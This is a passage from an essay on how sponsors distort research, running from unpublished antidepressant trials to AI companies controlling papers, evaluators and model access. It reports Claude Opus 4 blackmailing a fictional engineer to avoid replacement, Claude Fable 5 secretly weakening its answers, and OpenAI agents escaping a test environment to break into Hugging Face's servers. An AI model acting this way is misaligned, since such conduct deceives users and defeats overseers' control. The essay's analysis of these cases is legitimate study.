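The drugs' effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the published literature made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were. They still beat the placebo in the FDA's data. Trial size doesn't explain which trials were published, because the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones.

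The study could not establish whether companies and researchers had failed to submit the disappointing trials or journals had rejected them. Jeffrey Drazen, who edited the journal that published the study, replied that a third of the trials it published in 2003 had negative results, according to KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials*. His figure covers only that journal, so rejection could still explain the missing articles elsewhere, but authors decide which outcome to put first in the articles they do write.

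An article can report the right outcome and still mislead people who read only the abstract. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* added 31 trials of newer antidepressants to the original 74. Fifteen negative trials were published without a change of outcome, but five of their abstracts concluded that the treatment worked.

Reporting of antidepressant trials has improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four drugs approved from 2008 to 2013. Journals accurately reported seven of the 15 negative trials, compared with about a tenth for older drugs, and exaggerated the effect size by 0.05, down from 0.10. New rules on registering trials and reporting results had come in between the two groups of drugs, but four drugs are too few to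 show that the rules caused the change. The remaining gaps could still be large. A doctor looking up vilazodone in the journals would have found two trials, both positive, while the FDA knew of five more, all negative.

The problem extends beyond antidepressants. *Reporting bias in medical research* collects examples from 40 medical conditions, although a collection of examples cannot show how common the problem is.

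### A contract that blocked a paper

The FDA's files seldom show why a particular trial went unpublished, but the reason is on record for a trial of the thyroid drug Synthroid. In 1987 its manufacturer paid Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare Synthroid with three competing versions. She found that all four worked equally well, which meant that patients could switch to cheaper ones. Her contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent.

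The medical journal JAMA accepted Dong's paper and scheduled it for January 1995. Boots, which by then owned the drug, objected, and the university's lawyers told Dong that they would not defend her if the company sued. She withdrew the paper days before publication. Boots maintained that the study was badly flawed, and its own scientists published an analysis of Dong's data that reached the opposite conclusion. JAMA printed the original paper in April 1997, after press coverage embarrassed the drug's owners into allowing it.

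JAMA's reviewers had already judged the study good enough to publish. Sponsors sometimes have good reason to complain about a study's quality, and Boots could have printed its criticisms beside the paper. Instead, for two years, doctors could read the company's interpretation of the data but not the researcher's.

### How AI companies review their own researchers' papers

The drug company Boots needed a contract to block Betty Dong's study because she worked for a university. A large AI company employs many of the people who study its systems and usually reviews their papers before release, so it can stop a paper by withholding approval.

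The best-known dispute took place at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, had written a paper with colleagues about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google told her to withdraw it or remove its employees' names. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and that Gebru and her colleagues had submitted it for internal review only a day before their deadline. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google says it accepted her resignation, and she says it fired her. The paper passed a conference's peer review and came out in March 2021.

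That December, Reuters also reported that Google had introduced a review for "sensitive topics", which required researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on subjects such as face analysis. In one case, a manager told authors to take care to strike a positive tone. Unlike checking a paper for errors, which is ordinary quality control, that instruction concerned the company's image.

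In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made publishing research harder. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting, which they said was meant to protect the company's competitive edge, according to The Next Web's summary, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals. DeepMind also reportedly held back work showing weak performance by Google's own models and work on weaknesses in the models of its rival OpenAI, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

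These practices affect the literature differently. A company that delays every paper on a valuable technique is protecting a trade secret, and would do so whatever the papers found. Withholding a paper because the company's model did badly makes the published evidence too favourable to that model. Google's reason for protecting OpenAI is less obvious. Perhaps managers feared that OpenAI would respond in kind. If rivals spare each other in this way, readers of AI research lose the partial protection that readers of drug trials get from competition between sponsors. A delay can also be justified when a developer needs time to fix a security flaw before attackers read about it.

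All of those reports depend on one newspaper's mostly anonymous sources. In *Career Update* (2025), Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack and defend AI systems, writes under his own name that he left DeepMind after seven years because getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult". He objected to restrictions on security research and to papers written as cautiously as legal briefs. He had kept publishing only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say", so outsiders would have seen no sign of the problem in his list of papers. Less senior or less stubborn colleagues may have given up.

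Carlini does not describe any paper being blocked, and he was leaving for a competitor, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He thought Anthropic was willing to share safety findings and kept its training methods and product work private. But he acknowledged that he had received special assurances, and he advised readers never to trust a company completely.

At OpenAI, the complaints concern economic research. The economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025 and wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* says the company had reportedly become "more guarded" about negative findings, such as data on jobs AI might replace.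 At least two employees quit over the issue. The coverage is less extensive than it looks, because these articles and Landymore's *Closed Book* all retell a single WIRED investigation with four sources.

WIRED reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that as a leading developer it should build solutions as well as point out problems. This is a reasonable ambition for a company, but an economist who finds that AI is destroying a certain kind of job may not have a solution, and the finding would be useful without one. OpenAI also says it supports independent inquiry and brings in academic economists part-time to lead their own work. Those arrangements could produce findings that are unwelcome to the company, but whoever has the final say over publication decides whether readers see them.

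Contracts can discourage researchers from speaking even when no paper is under review. DeepMind employees' contracts bar them from disparaging the company, even after they leave, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which relays a Washington Post report from November 2026. Staff have petitioned to remove the clause. Google said that it did not plan to enforce it against former employees and that it had always encouraged open discussion of safety. It has begun leaving the clause out of new contracts but has not changed the old ones. An anonymous employee thought that an unenforceable clause could serve only to intimidate people. The petition makes it less plausible that the clause is just a leftover nobody bothered to delete. A researcher deciding whether to criticise Google must weigh a spokesperson's assurance against a signed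 contract, a month after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information.

### What outside evaluators may publish

Outside evaluations should be a check on developers' control, but developers can set conditions on those too. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies were privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

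The companies worried most that evaluators working in their offices could carry trade secrets to a rival. Negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Being watched might make employees less willing to speak frankly to evaluators, and the bar on working at two companies at once would make it harder to compare companies' practices.

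Cutting a report to protect secrets is not necessarily neutral, because it can also remove information about risks. Another person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that secrets and risks can overlap, which can lead to arguments and redactions. To explain why a safeguard fails, an evaluator may have to describe how it works. If that description is cut, readers could learn that a problem exists but not how serious it is.

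Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions were also changing. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers when it has made large cuts.

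Under OpenAI's arrangement, readers at least know that something is missing, which readers of the antidepressant literature did not. Anthropic's arrangement has a practical justification, since a newcomer can easily misread a complicated system. But a company could correct mistakes by commenting on a draft, as Boots could have done, without having the power to block publication.

### Access to the models

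A developer can affect research earlier by deciding who may study a model and how. Antidepressant researchers could not have tested a drug that its maker refused to supply, and outside AI researchers likewise cannot test a company's unreleased models unless the company gives them access.

The terms of service for released models commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards or to use a model's answers to build a competing model. The first rule is sensible for most customers, but researchers have to try to bypass safeguards to find out whether they work. Companies can exempt researchers they approve, which lets them decide who may test their safeguards.

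AI companies can also close researchers' accounts. In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of frames from well-known films. He and the psychologist Gary Marcus published their findings in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024, and reported that Midjourney had banned him, then banned him again when he opened new accounts to continue. A researcher who had less time, or whose employer worried about legal trouble, might have stopped after the first ban.

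Outside researchers who cannot search a model's training data often cannot tell whether a model that does well on an exam learned the subject or saw the questions during training. *Corporate Influence as the Modern ‘Thought Police’ of AI Research* (Varma, 2026) lists restricted datasets and non-disclosure agreements for university partners among several forms of "selective transparency". The opinion piece offers no evidence of how often companies use these practices.

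Limits on time and volume can bias results without anyone intending it. Suppose that a model gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 conversations. The chance that a team will see this at least once in *n* test conversations is:

chance of seeing the failure = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

If a model fails in about one of every 10,000 conversations, a team that can run 1,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of seeing the failure, while a team that can run 50,000 has a chance of more than 99 percent. If the developer gives ten teams 1,000 conversations each, about nine of them will honestly report that they found nothing, and anyone who counts papers will conclude the model is safe. Company staff are also limited in how much they can test when a launch date is close. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had given its employees nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o.

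Access to models can also skew research the way money does in industrial selection. A company might readily help economists who measure how much time its chatbot saves, and be slower to answer those who study lost jobs. Every resulting paper could be accurate, and the literature would still cover saved time far more than lost jobs. A register like the FDA's would not reveal this, because the studies that might have corrected the imbalance would never have started.

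Anthropic came close to biasing results more directly in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model would deliberately give weaker answers, without notifying the user, to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. Requests about biology or cybersecurity that triggered its other restrictions went to a less powerful model, with a visible notice. Anthropic said that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic and would avoid speeding up the people most willing to break its terms.

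Even such a small share of traffic could matter a great deal to studies of how well AI systems can do AI research, which is central to forecasting how fast they will improve. A team testing Fable 5 on such work might have reported the weakened answers accurately and still underestimated the model. Repeating the test would not have helped, since the same restriction could have affected every attempt.

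The critics included people who usually support strict safety measures. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Within about a day of the release, the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible. The limits stayed, but researchers who can see them can exclude the affected answers from their analysis.

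The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that, as another condition of access, Anthropic stores users' prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it flags a violation. The company needs the records to run its safety checks. Researchers who probe a model for harmful answers are especially likely to trigger a flag, so the developer may hold a record of their tests long before they publish.

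### When companies publish findings against themselves

AI companies also publish a good deal that embarrasses them, often in system cards, which are reports on how they tested a model and what went wrong. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it included in their system card the results of a test of factual questions about people. The older o1 model had made up answers 16 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for o3 and 48 percent for o4-mini.

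A month later, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model played an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it with another AI system and was having an affair. In 84 percent of runs it tried to blackmail the engineer, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values.

These disclosures show that companies do not hide everything unfavourable, but some disclosures were more damaging than others. Anthropic presents itself as the company that takes danger seriously, so an alarming result from an artificial test fits its reputation and may even suggest that its product is powerful. The invented facts did not help OpenAI's image, but users would soon have noticed them anyway, so the company had little to gain by hiding the problem. Anthropic's disclosure of the hidden limits on Fable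 5 is stronger evidence of candour, because outsiders would have struggled to tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one. They learned of the policy from the model's system card, although Anthropic gave it only one paragraph in a 319-page document.

Companies don't always publish these reports on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one. On 2 April a spokesperson said the report was "forthcoming", but it had still not appeared a week later, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune also reported that OpenAI had been weeks late with the card for its Deep Research tool. Google did publish a report that spring, but 60 British lawmakers later accused the company of breaking its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Even a complete and accurate report can't help someone who has to decide whether to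 adopt a model before the report is published.

System cards cannot show how much a company has left out, even when they include bad results. The antidepressant literature contained three openly negative trials, but another 22 negative or questionable trials were never published. Turner and colleagues could work out the missing share because the FDA had a record of all 74 trials. No regulator has a comparable list of the tests that AI companies run on their own models, so an embarrassing result in a system card might be one of two that the company found, or one of 50. A company that had published all of them would find it difficult to prove that it had.

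## Who enters the field and who leaves

Researchers who cannot get grants, publish their results or reach the systems they study may leave the subject, and students may never take it up. A field takes longer to recover from losing people than from losing money. Congress can restore a budget in a year, but researchers with ten years' experience of a subject will be scarce if few people started working on it ten years ago.

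### A simple model of a field's size

The number of researchers in a field next year is the number who stay plus the number who join:

researchers next year = researchers this year × (1 − share who leave) + new entrants

Suppose a field of 100 researchers loses 10 percent of them each year and gains ten newcomers, so its size stays the same. A funding cut then reduces entry to two people a year for 20 years but doesn't change the share who leave. When the money returns, entry immediately goes back to ten a year.

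| Invented example | Researchers | Those with at least ten years in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 100 | 35 |
| After 20 years of low entry | about 30 | 17 |
| Five years after entry recovers | about 58 | 13 |
| Ten years after entry recovers | about 75 | 10 |
| Twenty years after entry recovers | about 91 | 26 |

The field shrinks by more than two-thirds even though no extra people leave. Once entry recovers, the field closes half of the remaining gap about every six and a half years. The number of experienced researchers keeps falling for another ten years, because the people who would have been gaining experience never entered the field.

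The recovery may be even slower than this, since newcomers need someone to train them. If each researcher can bring in at most one newcomer every five years, the 30 who remain can train only six a year at first. The field would then have about 48 researchers after five years and 69 after ten. But established scientists can also switch from neighbouring subjects, which would speed up the recovery.

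### Gun researchers before and after 2020

Only about 30 people in the United States studied gun violence full time in 2018, according to *Gun violence research hurt by shortage of funding, data* (Krisberg, 2018). The match with the invented field is a coincidence, since no comparable count exists from 1996. The estimate also leaves out part-timers, who did much of the work. Matthew Miller of Northeastern University told The Trace (2019) that he had taken on better-funded research into drug safety and use to make up for the lack of money for gun studies.

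Corujo and DiMartino (2021) report in *Decadeslong gap in gun violence research funding has lasting impact* that emergency physician Garen Wintemute's team at the University of California, Davis, fell from around 12 people to four. New researchers had good reason to stay away. Emmy Betz, one of the doctors who described the chilling effect at the CDC, was ten years into her career when well-meaning mentors warned her not to depend on gun research. According to The Trace, funders with little money also preferred people with long publication records, most of them older white men.

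*Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations* is the best attempt to trace who entered the field. For that paper, Douglas Wiebe of the University of Michigan looked for researchers whose first paper on guns had no senior author who had ever led one. He found 17 who started this way in the 1990s, 17 in the 2000s and 31 in the 2010s. If the funding freeze had nearly stopped entry, the figure for the 2000s should have been much lower than the figure for the 1990s.

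But publishing one paper doesn't mean a researcher stayed in the field, and people are more likely to start without an experienced mentor when there are few mentors. Of the researchers who started under an experienced author, only 35 percent had gone on to guide a newcomer's first gun paper, though some had entered too recently to have had the chance. Wiebe also began with prominent authors he knew of and then added their co-authors, and so on outwards, so he probably missed people who published once and gave up.

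Firearm research grew faster after 2020 than one would expect from the model. Cassandra Crifasi of Johns Hopkins University told The Trace (2024) that a firearm research conference drew about 60 people in 2018, while one in 2023 drew 700. The earlier conference covered only children and teenagers, so the comparison exaggerates the growth, but the field had clearly expanded.

Many newcomers were already experienced in other fields. Tami Sullivan of Yale had studied domestic violence for decades before she won her first grant for gun research in 2019. In a 2023 proposal, Massachusetts General Hospital asked for money to help a specialist in young people's substance use become a firearm researcher.

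Such people bring skills, but they still have to learn the subject. In 2021 Wintemute thought it would take another five to ten years to have enough experienced researchers. Researchers in seven states received 64 percent of the new federal funding awarded from 2020 to 2024, and the University of Michigan alone received 23 percent. Kelly Drane of Giffords blamed this concentration on the lack of researchers elsewhere.

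The Trump administration's cuts in 2025 therefore came at a bad moment. Five years into its recovery, the invented field has 58 researchers, 41 of whom joined after the money returned. If entry fell to two a year again, the field would shrink to 43 within another five years. Wintemute had spoken to several hundred mostly young researchers at a conference in December 2024. He told The Trace (2025) that they had "no idea what's about to happen", because they had not lived through the first freeze.

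### How many people leave after a political attack

Attacks drive out fewer researchers than one might expect. Of the 82 targeted NIH researchers who answered Kempner's survey, four had made large career changes because of the controversy. Two moved from posts where they had to raise their own salaries from grants to research jobs with guaranteed pay. A third continued the same research in another country. Only the fourth left academic research, writing that the controversy "ended my research career".

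Two of the 82 people left American academic research in about three years, a far smaller share than the 17 percent of respondents who dropped a study. The true number may be higher, because people who had left were harder to find and had less reason to answer. Still, the NIH had kept funding everyone on the list, and most people with a grant, a laboratory and a family nearby will put up with a lot before they move.

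Stem cell scientists had stronger reasons to move, since other countries and some American states welcomed their work. Levine's *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006) found that they were significantly more likely than biomedical scientists in less contentious fields to have received a job offer in the previous year, according to California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem-cell gold rush* adds that a disproportionate share of the offers came from California, although critics thought the state would have led the field even without its $3 billion programme.

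A later survey, *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists*, found that scientists tended to prefer countries with permissive rules. China also appealed to American researchers, but mostly to those in the Chinese diaspora. This suggests that family and language limit how many scientists a generous policy can attract.

Addresses on scientific papers, which record actual moves rather than job offers or preferences, show no exodus of American human embryonic stem cell researchers between 1998 and 2008. These researchers moved abroad somewhat more often in 2003, but the rise was small enough to be chance and soon reversed. Among those who moved to a new city, the share choosing California rose from about 5 percent in 2003 to 12 percent in 2006, after voters had approved the state's funding, and then returned to normal. The addresses cannot show who stopped publishing,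 so they miss anyone who left science altogether.

### Leaving American science in 2025 and 2026

The most alarming figures from 2025 also measure intentions. For *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in American biomedical laboratories that March. Barely half of the 916 respondents said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points below the share who recalled feeling that way six months earlier. The share likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points.

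Azoulay and colleagues had drawn up their list of laboratories for a study of management, so they had not selected for discontented people. But only 8.3 percent of those they approached responded, and worried scientists may have been more likely to reply. Respondents may also have remembered the previous autumn as happier than it was. The researchers could check this for 262 people they had interviewed before the end of 2024, but only on satisfaction with having done a PhD, because the interviews had not covered plans to leave.

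Evidence of departures is much patchier. In *Meet the researchers leaving the US because of Trump's funding cuts*, Ramakrishnan (2026) acknowledges that there is no way to measure the overall change. She describes Halley Froehlich, who studies how climate change affects seafood and moved to the University of Helsinki after delays to her federal grants. According to an advocacy coalition's report, foreign recruitment programmes have attracted scientists from more than half of American states, which could mean as few as 26 scientists.

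The American Institute of Physics has better evidence because it recorded what graduates did. According to Ramakrishnan, the institute found that people who completed physics doctorates in 2025 left the country at the highest rate in 30 years. The figure does not separate those who feared for their funding from those who had trouble with visas or found a better job abroad.

As with gun research, the greater damage may be that fewer young scientists enter the field. In 2025 the administration began requiring the NIH to pay many multiyear grants in a lump sum instead of year by year. Total spending largely caught up by the end of the fiscal year, but the NIH funded about 3,500 fewer grants than its annual average over the previous decade, according to Azoulay and colleagues. At the National Cancer Institute, the success rate fell from roughly one application in ten to one in 25. The drop doesn't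 show up in total spending, but it matters to young scientists, who need grants to open laboratories and hire students.

Several universities also admitted fewer biomedical doctoral students in 2025, and international students' interest in American graduate programmes fell by more than 40 percent in the first weeks of that year. Interest can recover quickly, but the smaller 2025 intake will leave fewer researchers to apply for their first grants in the 2030s.

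Established scientists report losses too. In June 2026, almost 1,000 people in ecology, evolution and marine science answered a survey for the American Society of Naturalists' *A technical report on the impacts of federal policies* (2026) and described lost jobs and training places for the second year running. The society had sent the survey to tens of thousands of people and only a small share replied, so the answers show that such losses happened but not how common they were.

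### Who stays

Some researchers are more likely than others to leave a threatened field. Those who stay may care most about the subject, have the safest incomes or hold the strongest political views. Wintemute, who also worked as a physician, spent more than a million dollars of his own money to keep his centre going, which few researchers could have afforded, however much they cared.

This can change a field's average opinion even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 researchers are firmly convinced that stricter gun laws save lives and 70 are undecided. Under pressure, 5 percent of the convinced and 15 percent of the undecided leave each year. With no newcomers, 18 convinced researchers and 14 undecided ones remain after ten years, so the convinced have gone from 30 percent of the field to 57 percent. Industrial selection follows much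 the same arithmetic, but here the research's opponents might be doing the selecting, and their attacks would leave the field more hostile to them than it was before.

New researchers may also differ from the people they replace. KFF Health News describes a generation that grew up with mass shootings and is determined to investigate the harm guns do. That is a good reason to choose a subject, but if most researchers in a field share this motive, they might be slow to notice evidence that a gun law does not work. However, researchers who expect hostile scrutiny may also check their results more carefully.

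There is no good before-and-after measure of gun researchers' opinions, so all this is plausible but not established. The indirect evidence is mixed. Lin and colleagues describe how the Justice Department's research arm kept paying for gun studies, which gave criminologists a better chance of staying than public health researchers had. But *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* shows a parallel fall and recovery across disciplines, which is evidence against a large shift between broad disciplines but not against a shift in opinion within them.

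### From universities to AI companies

Money is still available in AI. Companies are competing for researchers, and those who leave universities usually join a company whose products they might otherwise have examined from outside.

Pay is one reason researchers move to AI companies. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for staff in 2025 pushed offers to the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Access to computing power would give some researchers a reason to move even if the pay were the same. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than a university can normally afford, and someone who wants to study the inner workings of such a model may have to work for its developer.

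In the model, each of these moves takes a researcher out of the universities and into a company. If companies hired an extra five of every 100 university researchers each year, the invented field would settle at about 67 people instead of 100, even with ten newcomers a year. The total number of AI researchers could still grow, but fewer of them would be free to publish without an employer's approval, and fewer would train students outside the companies.

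The move also changes whom a researcher can safely criticise. University researchers are free to criticise a company, but they know less about its systems and may hesitate if they need its cooperation or hope to work there. Employees know much more but usually need permission to publish it. Curi notes that the companies' largely relaxed policies let star researchers use social media to boast about their own work and attack rivals. Readers therefore see plenty of criticism of each company from its competitors' employees, and have reason to discount it.

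### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Early reports suggested that some sensitive material might have gone to an outside safety organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

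ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but did not say what they had shared. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and said that its work required a high degree of trust.

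Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to a letter the three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

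Both accounts could be partly right. The three may have broken a rule while doing what they thought their jobs required, and a company with valuable secrets has to be able to enforce its rules. The useful question is whether OpenAI would have dismissed people who handled information the same way but made the company look good, which outsiders cannot answer without knowing what the three shared.

The dismissals affect colleagues regardless of who was right. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about their dismissals had weakened its culture of open disagreement on safety. An employee who has to brief an evaluator now knows that a mistake about what to share, or a manager's later disagreement, could get them fired, so the safest response is to share less. CDC officials reasoned similarly about gun studies when they did not know what "promote" meant. If OpenAI explained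 exactly which disclosures it considered unacceptable, its remaining staff would have less to fear.

### Staff dissent in autumn 2026

The dismissals came while AI company staff were unusually outspoken. By early October, more than 1,000 people had signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", one of several letters that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had supported. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and publicly attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. In November, DeepMind staff were petitioning against non-disparagement clauses.

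Some of this pressure seems to have worked. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Employees say they helped change the company's position on regulation. OpenAI acknowledges a lot of internal debate but says its positions depend on what it sees in its own technology. Executives had other reasons to change position, including public hostility to AI and a run of safety incidents.

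Gun researchers were scarce too, but employers weren't competing to hire them. The best AI researchers can threaten to leave because a rival would hire them at once. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such people. A junior employee, or one whose visa depends on the job, has much less bargaining power.

Resigning also has a drawback for the cause. Coxon could speak more freely after leaving Anthropic, but he could no longer see its unreleased models or argue with the people deciding what to do with them. If the most worried employees are the most likely to resign, those who remain will be less worried on average. A later staff survey could then show growing confidence in the company's safety even if no one had changed their mind.

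## Whether outsiders believe the findings

Most people can't check a study themselves, so they judge it partly by who did it and who paid for it. The funding effect and the unpublished drug trials give them good reason to. But people can also discount a source too heavily or for the wrong reasons. Opponents who can't cut a field's budget may still encourage this by persuading the public that its researchers are partisans.

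### When it is reasonable to discount a source

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new AI model is safe. An independent team that tests models correctly calls 90 percent of safe models "safe", and wrongly calls 10 percent of dangerous ones "safe". The developer's own team also calls 90 percent of safe models "safe", but it says the same of 60 percent of dangerous ones. Bayes' rule tells the reader how far to move:

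new odds that the model is safe = old odds × (chance of this verdict if the model is safe ÷ chance of this verdict if it is dangerous)

The reader starts with 1 to 1 odds that the model is safe. A "safe" verdict from the independent team multiplies those odds by 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1), which raises the reader's belief to 90 percent. The same verdict from the developer multiplies them by only 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), which raises it to 60 percent. The reader should still give the developer's verdict some weight, because the developer's team is more likely to say "safe" when the model is safe than when it is dangerous.

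| Who tests the model | Calls safe models "safe" | Calls dangerous models "safe" | Belief that it is safe after "safe" | Belief that it is safe after "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent team | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Team that gains from "safe" | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Team that gains from "dangerous" | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |

A finding is more convincing when it goes against the interest of whoever reports it. In this example, the developer's report that a model is safe shifts the reader's belief by ten percentage points, while a report that it is dangerous shifts it by 30, because the developer's team seldom calls a safe model dangerous. An independent warning would still be more convincing. That would change if the developer's team called only 1 percent of safe models dangerous, and still 40 percent of dangerous ones. Its warning would then raise the reader's belief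 that the model is dangerous to about 98 percent.

These calculations go wrong when the reader misjudges what the source wants. Some organisations gain from alarm, such as a campaign group that depends on worried donors or a company that markets itself as careful. A reader who assumes that such a company wants to hear "safe" will treat its warning as a reluctant admission and put the danger at 80 percent, when 60 percent would be right. Readers could easily make this mistake with Anthropic's disclosure that its model tried to blackmail a fictional engineer. The opposite mistake is to take an independent team for a company's mouthpiece, which leaves the reader at 60 percent instead of 90. A false rumour about the team's funding is enough to cause this.

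Readers who are unsure whether a source is biased may judge it by whether it agrees with them, and this can be rational. Suppose two readers each think a testing team is equally likely to be independent or to benefit from finding a model safe. One thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model is safe, and the other 80 percent. When the team announces that the model is safe, the first reader's belief that the team is independent falls from 50 to 28 percent, while the second's falls only to 47 percent. Neither has made an error, but they now disagree about the team as well as the model.

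### How doctors judge company-funded trials

In 2012, Kesselheim and colleagues tested whether doctors discount research because of who funded it. As NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) describes, they gave 269 internists (specialists in adult medicine) abstracts of clinical trials of three invented drugs. They randomly gave each trial high, medium or low rigour by changing features such as the number of patients, the blinding and the dropout rate. They also varied the funding statement, so that some doctors read that a drug company had funded the trial, some that the NIH had, and some nothing about funding.

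In a study reported by the medical news site MDedge, doctors recognised good methods. They were 36 percent less likely to prescribe a drug after a low-rigour trial than after a medium-rigour one. But they were also 32 percent less likely to prescribe it if a company had funded the trial than if the abstract did not mention funding, and half as likely as when the US National Institutes of Health had funded it. Company funding therefore put them off almost as much as weak methods did, and its effect was similar whether the trial was rigorous or not.

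Kesselheim and colleagues found this worrying. They argued that a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its rigour, not its funding, according to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2012). NEJM Clinician lists an accompanying editorial by Jeffrey Drazen titled "Believe the data". But sponsored trials do as well as others on most quality checks and still favour their sponsors, so it is reasonable to discount even a well-run one.

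How much the doctors discounted sponsored studies is harder to defend. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as others. If the two groups had tested equally good drugs, about one in five of the favourable sponsored results would be due to sponsorship. That justifies some caution, but probably not being half as willing to use a drug. Prescribing is, however, a different decision from believing a result. The doctors also rated the same methods as less rigorous when a company had paid. Company funding may be a reason to suspect that an abstract leaves something out, but it does not change facts about the trial, such as how many patients dropped out.

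The participants knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures, which may have reminded some of them to be more sceptical than they would be at work.

Two other experiments found less scepticism. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* tested three versions of trial abstracts on general practitioners. It found no evidence that disclosing funding or conflicts of interest had a large effect on their confidence in the conclusions, though a small effect is possible. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of an invented antipsychotic about equally reliable whether or not they read that industry had funded it. They were more critical when the trial had a positive result.

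The psychiatrists' judgements did not match their general views of drug companies, which the study calls a "striking discrepancy". Those who met with company sales representatives or received company money found the trial more credible, and those with more research experience found it less credible. Doctors may therefore know about the funding effect and still fail to allow for it when they read a particular abstract.

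### What political advocacy costs scientists

Researchers can also lose trust through their own political activity. In October 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president, mainly because of Donald Trump's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) measured how learning about the endorsement affected people's trust. In the summer of 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans online and randomly assigned half to read a summary of the endorsement and the other half to read about the journal's new visual design.

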